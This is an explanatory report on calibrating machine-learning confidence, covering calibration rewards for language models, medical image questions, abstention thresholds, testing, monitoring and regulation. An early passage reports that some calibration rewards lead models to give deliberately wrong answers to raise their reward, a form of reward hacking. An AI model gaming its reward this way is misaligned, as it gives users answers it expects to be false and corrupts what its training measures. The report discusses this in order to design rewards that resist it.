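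$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p), \qquad\text{with slope}\qquad V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

The slope has this simple form because, at the best report, a tiny change in the stated confidence makes no difference to the expected reward. A higher chance of being right therefore increases the expected reward as long as a right answer is rewarded more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, it is enough to check that, at 0% confidence, a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one.

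| Reward | Right answer at 0% | Wrong answer at 0% | When a deliberate error earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −1 | 0 | When the true chance is below 50% |
| Correctness minus log loss | −∞ | 0 | When the true chance is below about 65% |
| Squared error alone | −1 | 0 | Whenever the model isn't certain |

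A developer who doubled the weight on calibration to improve it would thus reward the model for deliberately failing on every question it would probably get wrong anyway. Damani and colleagues had already warned against log loss for this reason, but their experiments didn't show a model exploiting such a reward. Tan and colleagues report that models do exploit such rewards on practical datasets, on some questions but not others, and that rewards which pass the check resist this. They count abstentions as wrong answers. A user who would rather have no answer than one with a 30% chance of being right might not mind some of the abstentions, but would certainly mind a deliberately false answer.

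Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the test that penalises errors. Imagine giving the model that test at every possible threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, and counting it as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$. Any weighted average of the resulting scores is a safe reward. With weights of $2(1-t)$, the average is exactly the RLCR reward:

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

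Other weights penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of the rewards tested gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, the reduction is 0.04 in both cases. In the experiments, models tended to err in the direction that their reward penalised less. A hospital could use this to favour underconfidence, though the stated numbers would then need correcting before anyone took them literally.

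### How well the calibration reward works

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

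| Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Trained for correctness, stated confidence | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Trained for correctness, with a probe | 63.0% | 10% | 53.9% | 38% |
| Trained for correctness, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
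| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

The base model's stated confidence was badly calibrated before any reinforcement learning. This limits the claim that base models are calibrated, but it doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured agreement among repeated answers. After training for correctness, the model's ECE equaled its error rate on both kinds of question, as it would if the model reported 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only half the time.

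RLCR is much better calibrated, and its accuracy on familiar questions is less than one point lower. But a fixed confidence would achieve part of the same improvement. Replacing every confidence of the correctness-trained model with 63% would have given it an ECE of zero on familiar questions and a Brier score of 0.23, compared with RLCR's 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, the same 63% would have given a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly better than the judge's 0.27 but worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's advantage over a single fixed number is real but far smaller than the fall in ECE suggests.

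*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics. In each cell, the first number is for training on correctness alone and the second is for RLCR.

| Model | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 56.9% → 54.8% | 40% → 22% | 47.6% → 46.0% | 50% → 20% |
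| Qwen3 | 66.6% → 66.0% | 32% → 16% | 47.2% → 51.0% | 48% → 22% |
| Llama, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 59.5% → 52.1% | 35% → 29% | 40.5% → 42.1% | 53% → 28% |

The calibration reward again helped in every case, but the Llama model lost seven points of accuracy in mathematics. In theory, a model can never increase its reward by giving a worse answer. From this we can predict where training should end, but not how quickly it will get there, and a model that has to learn two things at once may learn one of them less well.

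Calibration on unfamiliar subjects is also less impressive than the ECE suggests. RLCR cut Qwen2.5's ECE from 50% to 20%, yet the model's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 54% of the time. Most of the improvement must have come from lowering confidence in general. On questions unlike its training data, a model's stated confidence may also depend more on how consistently it gives an answer than on how often that answer is right. If so, the model would state high confidence in a misconception that it repeats in every attempt.

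Lee and Lee have the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, their method penalises any gap between the two stated confidences, and when it is wrong, the method penalises confidence in the reasoning. This reduced Qwen2.5's ECE on other subjects from 20% to 16% and recovered most of the lost accuracy. But with the extra penalties, honest reporting is no longer optimal. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best to report 40%. The method may therefore work partly by pushing the model towards underconfidence, which offsets its overconfidence. Focal loss does the same for image classifiers. Consistent with this explanation, the ranking of Qwen2.5's answers on other subjects didn't improve.

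### Reading the number from two tokens

Another weakness of stated confidence is that models use very few different numbers. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) count the effective number of values, which would be two if a model said "90%" for half its answers and "95%" for the rest. The count was below ten for a base model, a model trained on correctness and two models trained on calibration. Many right and wrong answers therefore got the same confidence, so recalibration can't separate them.

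Random variation adds to the problem because a model samples its stated probability like any other text. If it gives 60% half the time and 80% half the time when the true probability is 70%, its average answer is correct, but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always gave 70%.

Fan and colleagues instead reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate

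$$c = \sigma(z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}})$$

from their logits. This is the confidence of an ordinary two-class classifier. It can take any value between 0 and 1, it doesn't vary by chance once the answer is written, and training can adjust it directly by following the slope of the squared error. Reinforcement learning still takes care of the answers. Fan and colleagues report the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, in both mathematics and programming.

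The training target combines whether the particular answer was right with how often the model was right over several attempts at the same question. This makes the target less noisy, but it pulls confidence towards the average for the question, so a good attempt and a bad one get more similar confidence scores than they should. The method also requires access to the logits, which someone who sees only a model's text doesn't have.

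### Medical answers

The simplest alternative is to leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on questions about X-rays and other medical images, measuring confidence by the agreement among 20 answers. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. The most accurate was right 65% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%. All eight had been through instruction training, so the result fits the prediction that agreement is a reliable guide only for base models.

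Larger models weren't consistently better calibrated, and no way of phrasing the request helped reliably. Platt scaling helped much more. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, it cut the average ECE of the mid-sized models from 42% to 4%, while the best prompt lowered it only to 36%. The 4% somewhat understates the error, which was still 10% when Byun and colleagues put the same number of answers in each group. They also fitted and tested the correction on the same collections of questions, so it might do worse on a new hospital's images.

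Platt scaling can't change the ranking of answers, so Byun and colleagues gave the correction a second input, a score for how likely the answer was to be a hallucination, meaning it wasn't grounded in the image. This raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7 points on open-ended questions.

A single diagnosis with a single confidence may be the wrong format, because symptoms often fit several conditions. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that the model lists several answers with a confidence for each. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average squared error of the confidences.

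On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a model trained this way scored 0.77 for coverage, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. It also used less than half as much text. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary version. Unlike the prediction sets of the conformal methods, these lists don't guarantee how often they contain a correct diagnosis.

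## How to write and test the requirement

A requirement for calibrated confidence should start from the decision that the confidence controls. Suppose a wrong answer from the brain-scan software costs the hospital 100, counting the harm to the patient, and a doctor's review always costs 5. If the software decides alone on a scan where its chance of being right is $p$, the expected cost is $100(1-p)$. This equals the cost of a review at $p = 0.95$, so the software should decide alone only above 95% confidence.

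### The abstention threshold

With an error cost of $E$ and a review cost of $R$, deciding alone is cheaper when

$$E(1-p) < R, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > t = 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

The hospital only has to say how many reviews it would do to avoid one missed tumour. It doesn't have to put a price on a missed tumour, because only the ratio of the costs matters.

The formula can also be used to check a proposed threshold. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical expert who wants software to label the parts of a CT scan only when it is 99.5% certain. That threshold implies that an error is as bad as 200 reviews. If the expert thinks 50 is more accurate, the threshold should be 98%.

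If the doctor is wrong on a share $r$ of the scans that the software sends to the doctor, a review costs $R + rE$ on average, and the threshold falls to $1 - R/E - r$. With $r$ at 3%, the threshold would be 92% instead of 95%. The hospital should measure $r$ on those scans, since they are probably harder than average.

Different errors can also have different costs. If a missed tumour costs 500 and a false alarm costs 50, the software needs 99% confidence to report "no tumour" on its own, but only 90% to report a tumour. Its confidence must therefore match its accuracy for each answer separately.

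### How much calibration error is tolerable

Suppose the software reports 97% confidence for scans it gets right only 90% of the time. It decides them alone at an average cost of 10 each, twice the cost of a review. In general, if the stated confidence is above the threshold $t$ but the actual accuracy $q$ is below it, each scan costs an extra $E(t-q)$, which here is $100 \times (0.95 - 0.90) = 5$. Underconfidence also adds cost. If the software reports 93% for scans it gets right 98% of the time, the hospital pays 5 to review each one, when letting the software decide would have cost 2 on average.

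A misstated confidence does harm only when the threshold for sending scans to a doctor lies between the stated confidence and the actual accuracy. With a threshold between 60% and 96%, for example, the software should still decide scans alone if it marks them 99.9% and is right 96% of the time. Scans marked 60% that are right 40% of the time go to the doctor either way.

It follows that if the gap is never more than $\delta$, the extra cost is at most $E\delta$ per scan, and only scans within $\delta$ of the threshold can incur it. A hospital that will accept an extra cost equal to a share $k$ of one review can therefore tolerate a gap of

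$$\delta = k\,\frac{R}{E} = k\,(1-t)$$

With $k$ at one fifth, the scan reader's reported confidence can be off by one percentage point near its 95% threshold. If an error were as bad as 2,000 reviews, the threshold would be 99.95% and the tolerance would be 0.01 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor guide to these consequences because it counts a gap the same wherever it occurs. The table compares two programs that each read 1,000 scans and are perfectly calibrated except on the scans shown.

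| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a misstated confidence | 100 | 300 |
| Stated confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.7 points | 3 points |
| Extra cost of decisions | 500 | 0 |

Program A has the lower ECE but is the only one that costs the hospital anything.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) argues for judging uncertainty methods by the decisions they enable, not by how calibrated their probabilities look. Maganti had a network mark the blood vessels in photos of the retina and pass its least certain pixels to a person. The best uncertainty measure came from comparing the network's answers on six flipped and rotated copies of each photo. With a cut-off adapted to each image, passing on 25% of the pixels removed about 80% of the errors. Temperature scaling didn't improve the results, and the ECE was about 4% with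 or without it.

That result fits how Maganti set the cut-offs, using labelled images or the spread of uncertainty within each image. Such rules need only a good ranking. A hospital could likewise use its own labelled scans to find the score above which letting the system decide alone is cheaper than sending the scan for review. But if the cost of a review then doubled, the hospital would need the labelled scans again to find the new cut-off. With calibrated confidence, it could lower the threshold from 95% to 90% without them.

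### What the requirement should contain

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that machine learning components need to report calibrated uncertainty. It recommends dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and testing error rates and calibration in each. For a car, one scenario might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in the rain. The permitted error rate can vary by scenario because errors do more harm in some than in others.

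Here is how a requirement for the scan reader might look. The figures are made up, apart from the threshold derived above.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults referred for a brain MRI at five named hospitals |
| Right answer | Biopsy where there is one, otherwise a year of follow-up |
| Shift | All scanners in use at the five hospitals, slight motion blur, and tumours in 5 to 20% of scans |
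| Groups | Each hospital, each predicted class, and patients over 65 |
| Measure | Accuracy on scans with 95 to 97% confidence, and on all scans decided alone |
| Limit | At least 94% in the 95 to 97% range, and at least 92% there in each group |
| Sample | About 1,000 scans in that range, and 300 in each group |
| Fallback | A radiologist reads every scan below 95% or outside the stated conditions |

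The requirement treats accuracy near the threshold separately because the average over all automatic decisions can hide a problem there. If the software is right on 99% of 900 easy scans and 90% of 100 harder ones, its overall accuracy is 98.1%, but the hospital would save money by having a doctor read the harder ones. If somebody might tamper with the scans, the requirement also needs a limit on how far an attack may move the confidence, since an accuracy test can miss it.

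The system can handle the fallback itself, without a person. In an example from the National Academies, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. At night it could also turn up its headlights.

A vaguely worded requirement can have several meanings. The CT expert's 99.5% could apply to each pixel, each organ or the whole scan. If it applies to each pixel, a slice of 512 by 512 pixels could contain about 1,300 wrong pixels. Sicking and colleagues therefore propose turning each demand into acceptance criteria before choosing an uncertainty method and planning its tests. They want the tests to focus on dangerous situations and on inputs at the edge of what the model was trained on.

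The National Academies also recommend that a separate team test the system on data that team has specified and collected. Several teams can write the requirements independently, and close agreement between them suggests that the requirements are valid. A second team might have noticed the near-copies that inflated the early accuracy of Sharma's brain-scan classifier.

### How many cases a test takes

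To estimate an accuracy of about $p$ to within $d$ either way, with 95% confidence, a test needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. Confirming 95% accuracy within one point takes about 1,825 cases, and all of them have to be cases to which the claim applies. If only one scan in ten gets a confidence near the threshold, the hospital needs labels for about 18,000 scans. For the stricter threshold of 99.95% and its tolerance of a hundredth of a point, the formula gives about 192,000 cases.

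A good system can fail a pass-or-fail test through bad luck. Suppose the lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 94%. With 1,825 cases, a system that is right 95% of the time would pass only about half the time. The test would need about 4,500 cases for that system to pass nine times in ten while one that is right 94% of the time passes only one time in twenty. A system that is right 96% of the time needs only about 1,000 cases for the same assurance. Developers therefore benefit from aiming well above the limit.

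Each group tested separately needs its own set of cases. A looser limit of 92% for each group keeps the test to about 300 cases per group, but the hospital then risks an extra cost of up to 3 per scan near the threshold. Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If a good system has a 10% chance of failing the test in any one group, it has a 65% chance of failing at least one of ten separate group tests.

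Very rare errors are even harder to test for. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory where software checks the easy cases and people check the doubtful ones. The factory wants fewer than one in 10,000 products to leave with a defect. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to check about 30,000 outgoing products and find no defects. If it found one, it would have to check about 47,000 in total.

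Checking a calibration correction takes more data than fitting one. The National Academies say that calibration needs comparatively little data, as long as the data closely match those the system will meet in use, but this is true only of fitting the correction.

### From the whole system to one module

Many classifiers pass their confidence to another program instead of a person. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that warns pilots, before they land, of vehicles on the runway. A detector looks for vehicles in each camera image and gives each one a confidence. A tracker then follows each object from image to image and calculates the probability that it is real. The pilot depends on that final probability, so the question is how well calibrated the detector has to be for that probability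 to be reliable.

Their method derives a limit for the detector from a requirement on the whole system:

1. Define a failure of the whole system. Here the cost $C$ is the difference between the tracker's probability and an estimate of the true one, and the system fails if $C$ exceeds $c = 0.4$.
2. Set the largest acceptable share of failures, $\alpha$.
3. Run the system on test landings and measure the detector's calibration error $l$ for each tracked object.
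4. Sort the objects into bands by calibration error, and count how often the system fails in each band.

The requirement on the whole system then becomes

$$\sum_{l} P(C > c \mid l)\,P(l) < \alpha$$

The first factor describes how a calibration error of a given size affects the tracker, and the second describes how often the detector makes an error of that size. Once the first factor is known, the inequality limits the detector's calibration errors, allowing large ones as long as they are rare enough.

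The following made-up numbers show how this works with a limit of 5% failures.

| Detector's calibration error | Share of objects | Failures with a simple tracker | Failures with a better tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Over 0.2 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| All objects | 100% | 5.1% | 2.9% |

With the simple tracker, the system narrowly misses the requirement. The developers can either improve the detector's calibration or switch to the better tracker.

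Deglurkar and colleagues found this kind of difference among three real trackers. As calibration error grew, failures rose more sharply for the tracker that used only the latest confidence than for the other two, which used the average and spread of recent confidences.

They then brightened or darkened the images and measured the share of brightness changes at which the tracker still missed fewer than 45% of objects on average.

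| Tracker | Miss rate, normal brightness | Share of brightness changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 22% | 93% |
| Uses the latest confidence | 29% | 22% |
| Uses recent confidences, linear formula | 23% | 77% |
| Uses recent confidences, lookup table | 20% | 82% |

The tracker with the lookup table missed the fewest objects in normal light, but the one that ignored confidence tolerated the widest range of brightness. Giving a system access to a module's confidence can therefore make the system more fragile, and only a test of the whole system would reveal this.

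The derived limit is only as reliable as the data used to derive it. The failure rates for the runway system came from 12 landing scenarios, and chance inflates the measured calibration error of an object that appears in only a few images. The rates also came from a single detector, and the tracker could respond differently to a new one with the same calibration error, which might be underconfident where the old one was overconfident.

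### Do the good properties come together?

If accurate models were usually also calibrated and robust, a short requirement on accuracy would be enough. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on over 500 image classifiers. They scored each on five properties:

- accuracy on familiar data
- robustness to shift, meaning the share of that accuracy left when the data change
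- robustness to attacks that try to change the answer
- calibration, averaged over familiar and shifted data
- detection of inputs unlike anything the model should handle

The models sorted wildlife photos, satellite images or slides of lymph-node tissue. Corso and colleagues compared each model with others built by the same general approach to see which scores rise together. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

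| Pair of properties | Wildlife | Satellite | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift robustness and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Attack robustness and calibration | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Detection of strange inputs and calibration | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy and attack robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Shift robustness and calibration were the only pair of properties that rose together on all three datasets, and even for that pair, most of the variation had other causes. Part of the link may come from the scoring, because the calibration score includes shifted data, where a model that loses less accuracy has less room to be overconfident. More accurate models had a weak tendency to be easier to attack.

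Corso and colleagues conclude that models chosen for one property can still vary widely in the others. A requirement therefore has to name each property that matters and specify a test for it. The study is from 2023, and the relationships between properties may differ for newer or much better models.

Some techniques improved several properties at once. Ensembles improved all of them except the detection of unusual inputs, and starting from a large pretrained model improved robustness to distribution shift, calibration and detection. Only adversarial training gave consistently large gains in robustness to adversarial attacks. Temperature scaling usually improved calibration and left the other properties almost unchanged, so a team can choose a model for its other strengths and calibrate it afterwards.

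Corso and colleagues also average the five scores into one. An average is useful for comparing models but unsafe as a pass mark. A model that scores 0.9 on four properties and 0.2 on calibration averages 0.76, higher than a model that scores 0.75 on all five. Corso and colleagues set no pass marks for the separate properties because acceptable limits depend on the use. In aviation, the permitted failure rate can be as low as one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so the case that a system meets it has to rely on the design of the whole system.

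### Do people use confidence well?

The 95% threshold is meant for systems where the software applies it. When people see the confidence and decide for themselves, the result also depends on how they react to the number.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a model that was right in 80% of cases. They learned after each case whether they had been right and earned a bonus for good answers.

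| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| The model's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and that the model is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, with the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, with the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without advice. They also did slightly better than the model alone. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers to doubt, so it isn't surprising that it helped so little.

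The experiment also deliberately made the model's stated confidence misleadingly high in half of the cases where the model was wrong. People who saw the confidence were less likely than those who saw only the answer to follow the model when it was wrong and its stated confidence was low. They were more likely to follow it when it was wrong and its stated confidence was high, so showing confidence makes overconfidence more harmful.

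*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a paper on advice for doctors, uses the same experiment to recommend showing a system's record on similar cases. That is a reasonable option, but the experiment doesn't show that it works better than ordinary confidence, which scored one point higher. That difference is too small to favor either, and none of the participants was judging patients.

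In a study of skin cancer, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that an AI's advice improved novices' judgments when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The AI performed much better than the novices on average, and novices with its advice never outperformed the AI alone.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), is the most direct challenge to calibration. They asked people to date paintings, recognise cities, spot sarcasm and guess incomes. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then move their mark. In early tests they did so only about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were on every task.

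Vodrahalli and colleagues used those tests to train a model of how people respond to advice. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. If the advice originally had a confidence of $\sigma(A)$, with $A$ above zero, the display showed

$$\sigma(\alpha A + \beta)$$

This is the same formula as Platt scaling, but they fitted it to improve people's decisions rather than to match actual accuracy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, advice with 60% confidence would be shown with 80% confidence. The fitted version exaggerated confidence similarly but never changed which answer the advice recommended.

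The exaggerated advice led to better final answers than the original advice on nearly all tasks, with about 50 people per task. In a repeat with British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The gains were largest where the advice was best. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people on their own.

This shows that people sometimes make better use of miscalibrated advice than of calibrated advice, but it is weak evidence for exaggerating confidence in practice. The participants knew much less than the adviser, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. A radiologist who is as good as the software could do worse by trusting it more. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration. People who use a system every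 day might learn that "80%" means 60% and start to discount the system's stated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the AI in their experiments can mislead users and that the method is not suitable for practical use.

A sensible compromise is to use calibrated confidence for automatic decisions inside the system and to test the display separately with the people who will use it. The requirement can then set a second limit, a minimum accuracy for the person and the software together. The test should include cases where the system reports high confidence in a wrong answer, since people are least likely to catch those errors.

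### Monitoring after release

A system that passes its test can drift out of calibration as patients, equipment and treatment change. Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals and followed them for nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they came to overstate the risk, the regression models most of all. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed this drift.

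Monitoring calibration requires correct answers, but a system doesn't collect them for the cases it decides alone, which matter most. Doctors label only the scans that the scan reader passes on, all of which have less than 95% confidence. To check the rest, the hospital also has to send a random sample of them to a doctor.

Suppose the software decides 1,000 scans a week on its own and is right on 97% of them. The hospital checks 50 of these each week, so in four weeks it should find about 6 errors among 200 scans. If accuracy falls to 92%, it should find about 16. An alarm set at 12 errors in a four-week period would catch that fall almost nine times in ten and would go off by mistake about once every four years. The checks cost the hospital 250 a week, far less than the extra 5,000 a week the fall would cost.

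Monitoring the inputs or the average confidence needs no labels and can give an earlier warning, for example when a new scanner arrives. But some shifts barely change either, so this monitoring can't replace the random checks.

Frequent scheduled recalibration can also do more harm than good if each round uses few labels. If a hospital re-estimated accuracy near the threshold every month from 100 labelled scans, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about two points, twice the error the hospital was willing to tolerate. It is safer to check on a schedule and recalibrate when the checks show a real change, or when the hospital knows that something has changed, such as a scanner. After an alarm, the hospital can send every scan to a doctor until it finds the cause. It then needs to test the new correction on scans that it didn't use to fit it.

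The National Academies mention methods that adjust calibration continuously while a system is in use. These may suit systems whose predictions can soon be checked, such as a car predicting where a pedestrian will be in three seconds. Checking a diagnosis can take longer, since a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy. The National Academies also want a slower process alongside, in which developers detect new kinds of input, collect data on them and retrain the model. Retraining is needed because recalibration can lower the confidence on an unfamiliar disease but can't enable the model to recognise it.

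### What laws and standards ask for

Official texts ask for accuracy and robustness much more often than for calibrated confidence.

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; doesn't name calibration or uncertainty |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary, US | Valid and reliable systems; measures of uncertainty with performance tests |
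| DIN SPEC 92005 (2024) | Voluntary, German | Its whole subject is uncertainty quantification in machine learning |
| Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development (2021) | Guiding principles from US, Canadian and British regulators | Monitoring of performance in use; attention to uncertainty in inputs and outputs |

Article 15 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to perform consistently throughout their life. Manufacturers have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The article also covers inputs that attackers have altered to cause errors. A scan reader that reports no confidence could still meet the article's wording on accuracy.

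The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly covers uncertainty in test results, or how precisely a test has measured a system's performance. This is different from the confidence attached to each answer. The medical-device principles do mention uncertainty in a device's outputs, but they set no limit on calibration error.

The EU has postponed Article 15 along with its other rules for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The scan reader would normally fall under the later date. AI in machinery no longer falls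 directly under the Act's high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer that plans regular recalibration would therefore want to know in advance whether a new temperature counts as such a change. Manufacturers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, though Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they no longer have to follow a European Commission template. They can therefore build the plan around random checks of automatic decisions.

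Technical standards could make the law more specific. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish them, and that systems that follow the published standards will be presumed to meet the parts of the Act they cover. If one of those standards included a calibration test, most manufacturers of high-risk systems would probably run it. However, Legal 500 points out that the new dates will apply even if the standards are late again.
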